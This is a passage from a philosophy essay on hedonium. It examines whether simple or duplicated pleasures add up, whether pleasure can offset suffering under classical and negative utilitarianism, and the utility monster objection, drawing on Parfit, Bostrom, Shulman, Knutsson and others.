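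For super-beneficiaries, the answer depends on how their designers save money. Two digital minds who love each other and know they live in a simulation aren't deceived about anything important, and the theorems they prove are as true as any others. Nozick thought an illusion shared with others might be less objectionable than a private one. But a digital mind devoted to an unconscious character that acts as if it loves her is in the same position as Kagan's businessman. Such characters would probably cost much less to run than conscious friends, so anyone who thinks reality matters should expect smaller savings from virtual worlds than a hedonist would.

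## Do many simple or identical pleasures add up?

Hedonium can outweigh a civilisation only if pleasures keep adding up, however simple they are and however many copies already exist. Philosophers used the example of oysters to test such claims long before anyone thought of hedonium.

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who has been defending pleasure, to imagine a life of perfect pleasure with the mind of an oyster. Such a creature couldn't appreciate its pleasure, and Protarchus gives up his position. The usual hedonist reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that pleasure is a conscious experience, so a creature that isn't aware of any pleasure doesn't have any.

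Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, discusses an argument that the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart made in the 1920s. McTaggart compared a million years of excellent human life with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better.

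In Roger Crisp's version, reproduced in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*, you are a soul in heaven choosing between two lives on Earth. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77. Or you can be an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

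Suppose Haydn's life contains 100 units of well-being a year, or 7,700 in all, while the oyster gets a thousandth of a unit a year. The oyster catches up after 7.7 million years. In general, if a human life is worth $V$ and the oyster gains $r$ a year, the oyster has the better life once it has lived for more than

$$T = \frac{V}{r}$$

years. Deciding that Haydn's life is worth a million times more only postpones this to 7.7 trillion years.

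Non-hedonists can face this problem too. Even if $V$ includes the value of Haydn's symphonies and friendships, a long enough oyster life will be worth more than his, provided that his life has a finite value on the same scale as the oyster's pleasure and each year of the oyster's life adds as much value as the last. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* accepts this result and advises its readers to "Be An Eternal Oyster".

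Kraut considers whether the oyster's pleasures might not add up for the oyster. It wants food now but has no idea that it will exist tomorrow, so perhaps it has one good moment after another without its life as a whole getting better. But the same reasoning seems to imply that, for an animal with no sense of its own future, a month of pain is no worse than a minute of it, which is very hard to believe.

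### Muzak and potatoes

Derek Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004) moves the problem from one long life to many lives. If more total happiness is always better, then a population of ten billion people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. Parfit calls this the repugnant conclusion. He imagines that the people in the larger population never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". If each excellent life contains 100 units of happiness and each drab one a hundredth of a unit, the drab population has more total happiness once it exceeds 100 trillion people.

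Most people want to reject this conclusion, but Parfit shows that giving up the aim of maximising the total isn't enough to avoid it. His example starts with ten billion people at level 100. If another ten billion people also existed at level 50, on a continent the first group didn't know about, their lives would be well worth living and they would harm nobody, so it is hard to say that their existence would make things worse. If everyone were at level 80 instead, the worse-off group would gain 30 each, the better-off group would lose only 20 each, and the inequality would disappear, so this looks like an improvement. Twenty billion people at level 80 therefore seem no worse than ten billion at level 100. Parfit also gives a more elaborate argument in which every step is an improvement, and it ends with lives of muzak and potatoes.

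*The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, which argues for accepting the conclusion, attributes our resistance to a failure of imagination. This may be part of the explanation, since we can easily picture a barely worthwhile life as a miserable one. But Parfit thinks his example is fairly easy to imagine, because we only have to picture one drab, painless life and then suppose that there are a great many like it.

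### If the pleasure is intense

An efficient maximiser probably wouldn't build Parfit's drab world. As he points out, bringing each life up to the level where it begins to be worth living takes resources that produce no happiness themselves. Suppose that keeping a mind at neutral takes 10 units of energy, and that each further unit, up to 90, produces one unit of pleasure. A million units of energy could support about 91,000 minds with one unit of pleasure each, or 10,000 minds with 90 units each. The second option produces nearly ten times as much pleasure. So hedonium's pleasure is likely to be intense if each mind needs a lot of energy to stay at neutral, though very small minds that need little might still produce more pleasure in total.

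Parfit's best-known example about a single life depends on the longer life's pleasures being mild. He thinks a Century of Ecstasy would be better for him than a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though every day of the eternity would have some value. Hedonium could offer ecstasy for as long as the energy lasts, so the example doesn't count against it.

Parfit thinks we dislike the drab world for two reasons: everyone's life is barely worth living, and most of the best things in life are gone. He objects less to the Repugnant Conclusion if each person has one of the best experiences or activities once, such as hearing great music, and muzak for the rest of the time. Hedonium would fix the first problem but not the second, unless bliss is itself one of the best things in life.

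Parfit also argues that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. He uses this to defend utilitarianism against Nozick's utility monster, whose life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours. A supporter of hedonium could use the same defence, but she then couldn't cite the obvious appeal of a bliss that nobody can imagine.

### The same bliss a trillion times

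Hedonium's pleasures would also be identical, which Parfit's examples don't require. Suppose engineers run one blissful state on a trillion identical machines. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and he gives three main arguments for Duplication.

The first objection to Unification is moral. If it were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. Torturing someone would also add none if an exact copy of her suffering brain already existed somewhere.

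The second is that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, we could then neither cause nor prevent any experience, so worrying about how our actions make anyone feel would be pointless.

The third argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, a few unlucky observers will get 3.1 kelvin by mistake. We trust our own reading because, whatever the true temperature is, accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count as one, each distinct reading occurs only once, so accurate readings are no more common than mistaken ones and we lose this reason to trust ours.

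In a mailing list post, Bruno (2008) dismissed the argument from an infinite universe as "wishful thinking". A view can have terrible moral implications and still be correct, but Bostrom suggests that the meaning of "there are two experiences" may depend partly on how we should act and what we can infer. If so, the moral implications are relevant. Bruno's complaint also doesn't undermine the argument about evidence, because we plainly do learn from measurements.

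Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end of the table without moving there, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, not about how many experiences there are. There could be one experience at each end throughout, whichever of them we call yours.

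Each view has odd results. If Unification is true, your brain might produce experience tonight only between 10:32 and 10:34, because only then would it be in states that no other brain had ever been in. A hedonium project would need only one machine, or none if aliens had already built it. A builder who wanted more could give each of a trillion machines a slightly different background hum. Their states would then be distinct, so all of them would count, although they would feel almost exactly as they did before.

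Duplication can multiply minds without changing what happens in them. Bostrom imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. Engineers split every wire and component lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, placed where no current was crossing. Each half now works as a separate computer, and Bostrom concludes that there are two streams of experience instead of one. The insulation changes only what would happen if something blocked one side, since current could no longer flow around the obstacle through the other. A hedonium builder with thick wires could therefore double the bliss by splitting them. Bostrom also argues that if the parts are unreliable, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences.

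Even if there are a trillion experiences, they may not be worth a trillion times as much as one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines learning that all of humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies. You can keep one copy running for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose them all. On average one copy survives either way, so someone who adds up well-being should be indifferent. Dai would choose the certain option, and concludes that extra identical copies add little. He thinks this also explains why people see so little value in a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind.

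A commenter replied that if 50 more copies were safe elsewhere, indifference would look reasonable. But if a surviving copy makes the loss of the others unimportant, switching off all 100 for no reason should also hardly matter. Dai himself notices a similar problem, which is that if copies of us exist in other branches of quantum reality, his intuition seems to imply that we shouldn't much mind dying in this one.

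An infinite universe also poses a problem for people who add up every copy. Schwitzgebel argues in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (2023) that such a universe ruins decision theories that sum all the consequences of an action. If the universe already contains infinite pleasure, adding even a galaxy of hedonium leaves the total unchanged. Schwitzgebel still recommends celebrating the possibility of an infinitely repeating cosmos.

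### Goods that no amount of pleasure can match

Kraut's own answer to McTaggart is that some goods belong to a higher order than others, so enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower one. He says a student who writes many C papers is still worse than one who writes fewer A papers. Philosophers call this lexical superiority, because it works like a dictionary, where every word under A comes before any word under B. Davies's *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures* describes a reading of Mill that makes a stronger claim than Kraut needs, that even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is better than any amount of a lower one.

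Kraut thinks his view needs no explanation, because anyone who has experienced both kinds of good can see that it is true. But nobody has experienced thousands of years of mild pleasure. We know from experience what an hour of it is like, while the dispute is about what happens when we add the hours together.

Kraut's answer also allows a lot of repetition. He believes that well-being consists entirely of good experiences, but that pleasure is only one part of them. When we listen to an orchestra, the sound matters as well as our enjoyment of it, and so do the thoughts and memories it prompts. This is a reason to prefer rich minds to bare reward circuits, but it doesn't rule out making a trillion copies of the same rich mind. A hedonist could also use lexical superiority against him by claiming that ecstasy is the higher good, so that no number of ordinary happy lives could equal enough hedonium.

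The main cost of lexical superiority is that it is hard to say where the higher goods end. Start with Parfit's Century of Ecstasy and suppose that each step makes the pleasure 1 per cent weaker but ten times as long:

| Step | Intensity | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 98.01 | 10,000 |
| 917 | about 0.01 | $10^{919}$ |

Each step seems like an improvement, but 917 of them lead to the oyster's life. Anyone who prefers the century must therefore reject at least one step or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument.

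This argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Parfit points out that each step in the puzzle is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in his argument for the repugnant conclusion is supposed to make things *better*. The steps in the table are also supposed to make things better, so finding the mistake in the heap argument won't necessarily help us find one here.

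Parfit himself suggests rejecting a step near the top. He imagines the world losing Mozart's music in one step, Haydn's in the next, and then Venice and Verona. He thinks a change that destroys one of the best things in life may make the world worse, even if it benefits people overall. If this is true of any loss, he argues, it must be true of losing Mozart's music, because nobody could object to losing a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* when an even worse one remained. But Haydn's music is nearly as good as Mozart's, and other music is nearly as good as Haydn's. Parfit admits that his view sometimes seems "crazy" to him, but he can't see how else to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

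Lexical superiority also has a strange implication for choices involving risk. If no amount of muzak is worth as much as Mozart, and we weigh each outcome by its probability, we should give up any amount of muzak for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving Mozart.

Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, avoids lexical superiority by arguing that the quality and quantity of pleasures trade off against each other, as they do with wine. He thinks this helps Mill to answer Crisp's example, which compares Haydn's life with that of an oyster whose mild pleasure can last as long as we like. But at a fixed rate of exchange, a long enough oyster life would still be better than Haydn's. Haydn's life remains better however long the oyster lives only if the value of extra time also declines.

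### Making repeats count for less

Suppose each further run of a blissful state is worth 1 per cent less than the one before. If the first run is worth 1, even an unlimited number of runs can't be worth more than

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

A trillion runs of hedonium would then be worth about 100 times as much as one. A similar discount on duration would also explain where the steps from ecstasy to the oyster go wrong. Once a pleasure has lasted long enough, making it ten times longer adds too little value to make up for a 1 per cent loss of intensity. The pleasure's value never drops suddenly, though it still seems odd that so much extra time could be worth so little.

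Deciding how to count repeated pain is harder. If it also counts for less, the trillionth identical torture hardly matters. If it doesn't, many copies of a good civilisation can together be worse than nothing. A civilisation with one tormented person for every billion happy ones might be good overall, but as it is copied, the value of the happiness approaches a limit while the suffering keeps growing and eventually outweighs it.

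Bramble (2016) defends a kind of hedonism on which purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that pain poses a problem for this view. If repeated pains still count, Bramble has to treat pleasure and pain very differently. If they don't, eternal pleasure can be no better than eternal suffering. Two people could have the same pleasures and pains in their first 50 years, after which one relives the pleasures forever and the other relives the pains. Their lives would be equally good, because none of the repetition would count.

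Valuing many near-identical beings at less than their sum may also conflict with the usual way of handling risk, which weights each possible outcome in proportion to its probability. *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* argues that it does, treating a 1 per cent chance as something that happens in one out of 100 nearly identical worlds. If those worlds are all real, discounting similar people means discounting probabilities too. Someone who doesn't believe in parallel worlds can avoid this conclusion, but only by treating a chance of saving someone differently from a proportion of people saved.

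### A bonus for variety

Another option is to give every pleasure its full value and add a bonus for each new kind. Suppose the same energy could make a million identical units of bliss or 1,000 units that are all different. If a unit of bliss is worth 1 and each new kind earns a bonus of $b$, the varied collection is better only if

$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000b > 1{,}000{,}000 + b,$$

which requires $b$ to be more than 1,000. The novelty of each experience would have to be worth over 1,000 times as much as the pleasure in it. A builder who accepted this would pay more attention to novelty than to bliss, and might fill the universe with minds that differ only in the colour of their wallpaper. To prevent that, the bonus has to depend on *interesting* differences, and a precise account of these would probably have to include much of what pluralists value anyway.

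Variety seems more important when we think about whom to save. A commenter on Dai's essay imagines nine identical Bobs and one equally happy Alice, and says that if eight people have to die, they should all be Bobs. Many people would agree. But if we applied this reasoning to people who are merely similar, an ordinary person would have a weaker claim to rescue just because many others are like her.

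### Comparing claims one at a time

Some philosophers reject adding up pleasures when it treats people as interchangeable. Richard Yetter Chappell and his co-authors discuss Connie, who can save only one of two people and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her attitude is wrong, but adding may not be the cause. Chappell argues that utilitarians can value each person separately, so Connie should care about both people even if she has no reason to choose one over the other.

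On a stronger view, we should compare people's claims one at a time, so no number of mild headaches could outweigh someone's death. This gives us a reason not to sacrifice one excellent life to improve billions of drab ones slightly. It doesn't help with Haydn and the oyster, because only one soul is choosing and there are no competing claims.

It also works less well against hedonium than against muzak and potatoes, because each blissful mind might have a great deal to lose. And if many smaller claims can outweigh a larger one when the claims are close enough in size, the argument from small steps applies again. Saving ten people from paralysis might outweigh saving one life, saving 100 people from losing a leg might outweigh that, and so on down to the headaches.

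## Can pleasure make up for suffering?

A future full of hedonium might also contain suffering, perhaps even hedonium's painful counterpart, dolorium. Classical utilitarians subtract the pain from the pleasure and judge the future by what is left. Some critics doubt that this subtraction makes sense. Others think it makes sense but deny that any amount of pleasure can compensate for the worst pain.

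### What the subtraction needs

In an essay on measuring happiness and suffering, Simon Knutsson (2016) gives an example in which Ann suffers twice as much as Ben, Chloe and Diana are each happy. The total for the four of them is

$$-2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +1.$$

Doubling every number gives +2, so the size of the unit doesn't matter as long as it is the same for everyone. But if pleasure and pain have separate units, we could double only the pain, and then the total is −1. If the real neutral point is half a unit higher than we thought, each of the four numbers falls by 0.5 and the total is again −1. So we need a unit, a zero, and one scale that covers pleasure and pain in different minds, though rough figures would do. Knutsson doubts that feelings have even rough quantities of this kind, and reports that most economists share his doubts.

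Edgeworth's unit was the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a person can detect. Its appeal, as Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) explain in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, is that people can't perceive very small differences, so we can compare one person's gains with another's by counting the steps each perceives. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends this unit against his sceptical colleagues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. But Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman's essay on hedonium, points out that it is unclear what a noticeable difference would be for a fish, let alone for optimised hardware. He adds that building a machine to produce as many of them as possible might seem like cheating. Suppose a person can distinguish 100 levels between neutral and ecstasy, and engineers build a mind that can distinguish 10,000 levels between neutral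 and mild contentment. By this count, the contented mind feels 100 times as much pleasure as the ecstatic person.

Other candidates have their own problems:

- **Attention.** Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, takes up Thomas Hurka's suggestion that a pleasure and a pain are about equally intense if they occupy us equally. This works for everyday cases, but it can't rank two pains that both fill a mind completely.
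- **Choice.** Parfit proposed that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither, as when a climber endures the cold for a sublime view. He called this sense of "greater" normative, so people who disagree about whether the view is worth the cold can't settle it by measuring. Nor does anyone live through both Ann's pain and Ben's pleasure and choose between them.
- **Ratings.** *The comparability of subjective scales* tentatively defends the view that people's ratings of their own feelings are comparable. Hedonium can't fill in a questionnaire.
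- **Matter.** In a short video, Benthamite suggests building the happiest possible brain from a fixed number of particles and calling its happiness one unit. The most miserable brain made from the same number would supply the unit of suffering. This is admirably clear, but it makes the best pleasure equal to the worst pain by definition.

Adam Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* describes a psychological study in which people recorded their moods and the day's events for 56 days, while other people rated how good or bad those events would be for the average person. On days when good and bad events were about equally common, the participants reported more negative feeling than positive. Shriver takes findings like this as evidence that a unit of suffering lowers well-being more than a unit of enjoyment raises it. The study could equally show that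 bad events produce more feeling than good ones, with each unit of feeling counting the same. James Griffin had already suggested that if one unit of pain seems to cancel three of pleasure, we may have mistaken one unit of pleasure for three, in which case pain and pleasure still count equally.

Shriver answers that pleasure and pain may not be two ends of one scale. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar, though they no longer tried to get it. Suffering, by contrast, seems to bring with it a desire for it to stop. If he is right, this is a problem for Moen's view that pleasure and pain lie on a single dimension. His view still allows rough comparisons, since torture is plainly more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean, but adding up pleasure and suffering across a galaxy would require much more than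 rough comparisons.

### Does bliss cost as much energy as agony?

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman assumed that the best hedonium would produce as much pleasure per joule ($H$) as the best dolorium would produce pain ($D$). If feeling pleasure fully requires memory, reflection and a link to decision-making, feeling pain fully presumably requires them too. Any imbalance between pleasure and pain that evolution left in us needn't carry over to hedonium and dolorium.

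In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that far more states of a body are deadly than healthy, so there is no reason to expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. Gwern added that horrific pain is easy to cause, by stimulating a few nerves, while great pleasure is hard to cause. When Shulman replied that these are facts about evolved animals, Gwern restated the objection in terms of thermodynamics, arguing that if pleasures are ordered, low-entropy states and pains are disordered ones, pleasure will always take more energy to create and maintain than pain.

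Shulman answered that the order is in the healthy organism, not in its pleasure. Evolution attached pain to injury, which is a kind of disorder, but the designer of an artificial mind could leave out that connection. This seems right to me, since a circuit in agony could be as orderly as one in bliss. Gwern's last point was that a mind with goals in the outside world, and accurate information about it, can be satisfied only if the world is in good order, which takes a lot of energy to arrange. This doesn't affect hedonium's yield, because hedonium gets no information about the outside world.

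Knutsson's more basic complaint is that nobody has said what $H$ and $D$ count. He imagines comparing units of fear, "fearons", per joule with units of pride, "pridons", per joule. We couldn't say which is more efficient without knowing what one unit of each is.

He also points out that a sum of pleasure or pain doesn't measure its intensity. Hardware that produces a vast number of mild pleasures might yield more pleasure per joule than hardware that produces a few intense ones. So $H$ could equal $D$ even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Someone who thinks that extreme agony is worse than any number of mild aches would then find little comfort in the equality. The comparison also covers only the energy that finished machines use, and machines for producing pain might be easier to design and build.

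Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, questions whether the worst pains have opposites. On some Epicurean views, the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain. If so, hedonium could be no better than a calm mind, while dolorium would be as bad as ever. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports intense bliss from drugs and meditation but denies that pleasure is a positive state. Many people would say their own bliss was obviously positive, and there is no obvious way for either side to correct the other.

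Mathison defends a more modest asymmetry. He believes the worst pains people can feel are far more intense than their greatest pleasures. Each additional match burn adds pain, whereas a massage eventually stops being pleasant. But he presents this as a fact about humans and says we can imagine beings without this limit, so Shulman could agree with him.

Shulman's equality therefore remains a default guess. Vinding objects that the essay never justifies it, and Mathison quotes Moore's warning that we have "no title whatever" to expect ethical truths to be symmetrical. If we know nothing about either machine, I think it is reasonable not to favor one over the other, but that is a poor basis for confidence that a galaxy's pleasures will outweigh its pains.

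### Omelas and the genie

Suppose someone solves these problems and finds that the future will contain much more pleasure than pain. A negative utilitarian may still think it would be a bad future. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes four versions of the view:

- **Absolute:** only suffering counts.
- **Lexical:** happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however slight.
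- **Lexical threshold:** happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no happiness can outweigh it.
- **Weak:** suffering counts for more than happiness, at some finite rate of exchange.

Pearce explained his view to Raal using Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*. Omelas is a city of delights whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. Everyone knows about the child, and most accept the arrangement, but a few leave and never return. Pearce says he would walk away, because he thinks immense happiness does not justify the suffering of even one child.

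Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that our sympathy for those who leave has much to do with weighing happiness against suffering. Leaving doesn't help the child. He thinks we judge that the citizens are wronging the child, and we want no part in it. To separate the two ideas, he imagines a case where the child lives in a far-off country and her suffering does nothing for Omelas, but rescuing her would destroy the city. He doesn't have the same reaction to this case. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing a similar case, says that his own reaction stays the same after this kind of change.

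Pearce's second example is a genie who offers to make his pleasure grow super-exponentially if another person's suffering grows exponentially. He thinks a classical utilitarian has to accept, and calls the prospect morally obscene. Suppose that on day $n$ the victim suffers $2^n$ units and Pearce enjoys $2^{n^2}$. On the fifth day, the victim suffers 32 units and Pearce enjoys about 33.6 million. Even someone who counted suffering a million times as heavily as pleasure would think that day worthwhile, and every later day more so. Weak negative utilitarians would therefore have to accept the offer too. Refusing it requires a lexical view or a principle against using people in this way. If the genie instead offered one person both the suffering and the pleasure, she might well refuse, but the offer would no longer seem obscene.

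Mogensen has a better argument for a threshold, though he doesn't endorse its conclusion. It has two main premises:

1. Some number of lives spent in agony is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many wonderful lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living makes the whole addition bad.

From the first premise and some standard assumptions about ranking populations, he shows that a single life of sufficient agony is worse than any number of the slightly bad lives. Enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones, so one tortured life can too. A classical utilitarian will reject the first premise and say that enough slightly bad lives are worse than the agony. That is consistent, since she already lets small pleasures add up without limit, but many people find it even harder to accept that small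 pains do.

### Have we felt too little pleasure to judge?

Classical utilitarians can attribute our reluctance to inexperience. Many of us have felt or seen terrible pain, but nobody has felt anything like hedonium. When a reader said he still cared more about preventing torture, Shulman suggested that the reader would be less negative if he had fully experienced both extremes.

Vinding replies that most of us haven't felt the worst suffering either, so more experience could shift our views in either direction. He also cites people who give milder pains priority over even their most intense pleasures, which is hard to explain by saying the pleasures were too weak. Bias may also make us too ready to believe that life's pleasures justify its pains. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks evolution gave us an "existence bias" that makes us favour going on living almost no matter what.

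I doubt that these biases can settle much, since each side can always propose another. It is more useful to ask whose judgement counts. Shulman says that great pains combined with much greater pleasures could be "satisfying on balance". Vinding objects that some people in agony declare that nothing could ever make up for it, and that we overrule them if we call the total satisfying. A hedonist can answer that someone in ecstasy might be just as sure that it was worth any amount of suffering. But Vinding thinks the two cases still differ, because nobody misses the ecstasy if we never create the ecstatic person. Anyone who accepts hedonium has to reply that an empty galaxy is a great loss even though nobody is there to miss anything.

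### What a trade is worth to the person making it

Ord objects that negative utilitarianism would stop people from making trades that are good for them. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to their well-being. If suffering counts three times as much morally, the trade is worth $10 - 15 = -5$, so a weak negative utilitarian should prevent it even though it benefits everyone. The lexical view is harsher. Suppose someone in a utopia pricks her thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and the pleasure of the rose outweighs the pain for her. Ord says a lexical negative utilitarian would reduce everyone in her world to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick.

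Mathison's work suggests how weak negative utilitarians could avoid overriding people's interests. He argues that pain is worse *for the person who feels it* than equally intense pleasure is good for her. Someone who agrees could build the extra weight for suffering into each person's well-being instead of adding it afterwards. She would then approve of every trade that really benefits everyone. But she would also be maximising total well-being, as classical utilitarians do, and would disagree with them only about how bad pain is for people. Weak negative utilitarians therefore have to choose between overriding people's interests and holding a view much closer to classical utilitarianism than its name suggests.

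Threshold views avoid this problem for mild suffering, but they face a spectrum argument like the one that leads from ecstasy to the oyster. Ord's version runs from agony to a pinprick. He argues that enough happiness can outweigh even agony unless there is a sharp break somewhere on the spectrum. A defender of thresholds can resist both arguments at the same step.

### Ending the world

The most familiar objection is that negative utilitarianism would favour killing everyone. In 1958 R. N. Smart gave the view its name and pointed out that a ruler who could destroy the world painlessly would have a duty to do it. He was criticising Karl Popper, who had written that suffering makes a direct appeal for help and that there is no similar call to make a happy man happier. Popper replied that he had meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

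Knutsson (2017) argues in a separate paper that this objection gives no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill all of us and replace us with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater, even if we already lived in a paradise without suffering. It also implies that killing everyone without replacing them would be right if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness.

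Knutsson finds the classical version harder to accept, because we sometimes think it right to kill to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but there is no such precedent for killing people to make room for happier ones. He adds that the usual excuses help both theories equally. Utilitarians can say that killing everyone will probably never have the best consequences, for negative utilitarians partly because beings that suffer might evolve again with nobody left to help them. They can also say that good people develop dispositions that would stop them from killing. But neither excuse makes the killing wrong when it *would* have the best consequences.

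In *The Pinprick Argument*, a 2005 BLTC Research paper, Pearce imagines a world whose pleasures and pains exactly balance. One more pinprick would make the total negative, so a classical utilitarian who could end that world apparently ought to do so.

These replies work well against classical utilitarians, who have made the objection most often, but not against someone who believes that people have rights or that well-being isn't the only thing of value. They also leave out part of what makes Smart's case disturbing. A classical utilitarian who empties a paradise must put something happier in its place, whereas an absolute negative utilitarian would be content to leave it empty. Knutsson deliberately concentrates on the killing, but people can object to the emptiness as well.

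Mogensen notes that a threshold view needn't lead us to choose extinction. It ranks outcomes but doesn't settle what we should do, and we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. We could also set the threshold so low that we aren't sure anyone will ever live a life that bad.

### Why Pearce argues for bliss

David Pearce would press an off-switch for all suffering, but he spends his time promoting superhuman happiness, partly because no such switch exists. In *The Pinprick Argument* he says that even planning to end the world would cause distress and that the plan would fail, so a consistent negative utilitarian must oppose it. He told Raal that he wants the law to enshrine the sanctity of life, because everyone should feel safe. He would even permit a single pinprick in an otherwise perfect utopia rather than end the world to prevent it, since the fear of annihilation would hurt far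 more than the pin.

Persuading people not to have children wouldn't work either. The people it convinced would leave no descendants, and people who love life would go on having children. But parents don't need a theory about suffering to choose genes for happier children. Under what Pearce calls indirect negative utilitarianism, the way to end suffering is to offer people something they already want. He adds that anyone who begins by admitting they would press the off-switch immediately loses most potential allies.

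Once suffering is gone, a negative utilitarian can be indifferent between people at +70 and people who are merely never unhappy. Pearce clearly isn't indifferent, so either he values pleasure for its own sake or he thinks the higher levels make the end of suffering more popular and more secure. He also suggested a compromise to Raal, in which a civilisation living on gradients of bliss is surrounded by vast expanses of hedonium. This would give classical utilitarians almost everything they want, and a negative utilitarian could accept it too, provided the hedonium never suffered.

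### A galaxy with some dolorium in it

Let $w$ be how many times as much a unit of pain counts as a unit of pleasure. Shulman's formula for the value of a colonised galaxy then becomes

$$V = E_h H - w\,E_d D.$$

Suppose hedonium gets 99 units of energy ($E_h$), dolorium gets one ($E_d$), and $H$ is 1. An empty galaxy is worth zero.

| View | Weight on pain | Value if $D = H$ | Value if $D = 10H$ |
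|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 98 | 89 |
| Weak negative | 10 | 89 | −1 |
| Weak negative | 1,000 | −901 | −9,901 |
| Lexical, or threshold if dolorium passes it | No finite weight | Worse than empty | Worse than empty |
| Absolute negative | Pleasure counts for nothing | −1 | −10 |

For a classical utilitarian, the dolorium hardly matters. Shulman concluded that classical utilitarians could be optimistic about the future, because even weak benevolence might lead to moderately more hedonium than dolorium. But someone who gives pain more than 99 times the weight of pleasure should prefer an empty galaxy, even if $H$ equals $D$.

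The formula contains only the product of $w$ and $D$, so a tenfold difference in either has the same effect. As Knutsson points out, two people who disagree about such a galaxy may disagree about ethics or about engineering, and we can't tell which from their verdicts. The two people may not know either until someone defines the units.

The amounts of hedonium and dolorium may also rise together. Hardly anyone would want dolorium for its own sake, but a commenter on Shulman's essay observed that it could be used as a threat. If a powerful group cared only about pleasure and pain, its rivals could demand resources by threatening to torture vast numbers of minds. The threat would be pointless against people who didn't care, so the futures with the most hedonium may also be the most likely to contain dolorium. Shulman asked in reply whether such threats would be more common than promises of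 extreme pleasure. Promises would work on the same group, and a rival who kept one would create more hedonium. But hedonists would still have a reason to hide how much they care from potential blackmailers.

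## May existing beings be sacrificed or replaced for happier ones?

Turning an empty galaxy into hedonium would take nothing from anyone, but happier beings on Earth would need energy and materials that we already use. Robert Nozick based an objection to utilitarianism on this kind of conflict. He imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from each sacrifice than their victims lose, so maximising total well-being seems to require sacrificing us all in "the monster's maw".

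Suppose ten people and one monster have 100 loaves to share. Each loaf gives a person 1 unit of well-being and gives the monster 100. If every person gets ten loaves, total well-being is 100. Each loaf moved from a person to the monster raises the total by 99, so the total is greatest, at 10,000, when the monster has every loaf.

Most of us gain less and less from extra food, and a monster might too. In the logarithmic version of Edgeworth's model, each being's share is proportional to its capacity for pleasure. A monster with 1,000 times our capacity would take 99 of the 100 loaves from ten people. If it shared with the world's 8.3 billion people, it would get only about one eight-millionth of the total. Nozick's monster must therefore keep gaining enormously from extra resources, however much it already has. A digital mind that could keep buying speed might come close to this. A fast-growing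 population of digital minds would come closer, because each new mind starts with nothing.

### A monster in misery

Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life as good as the utility monster's. That life would have to be good enough to outweigh the misery of billions of people on starvation rations, which a small fraction of the monster's wealth would relieve.

In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), Chappell agrees that he can't imagine such happiness. He suspects that readers picture a creature only somewhat happier than they are, and rightly judge that feeding everyone to it would be terrible. Utilitarians would agree, because feeding everyone to a creature like that would lower total well-being.

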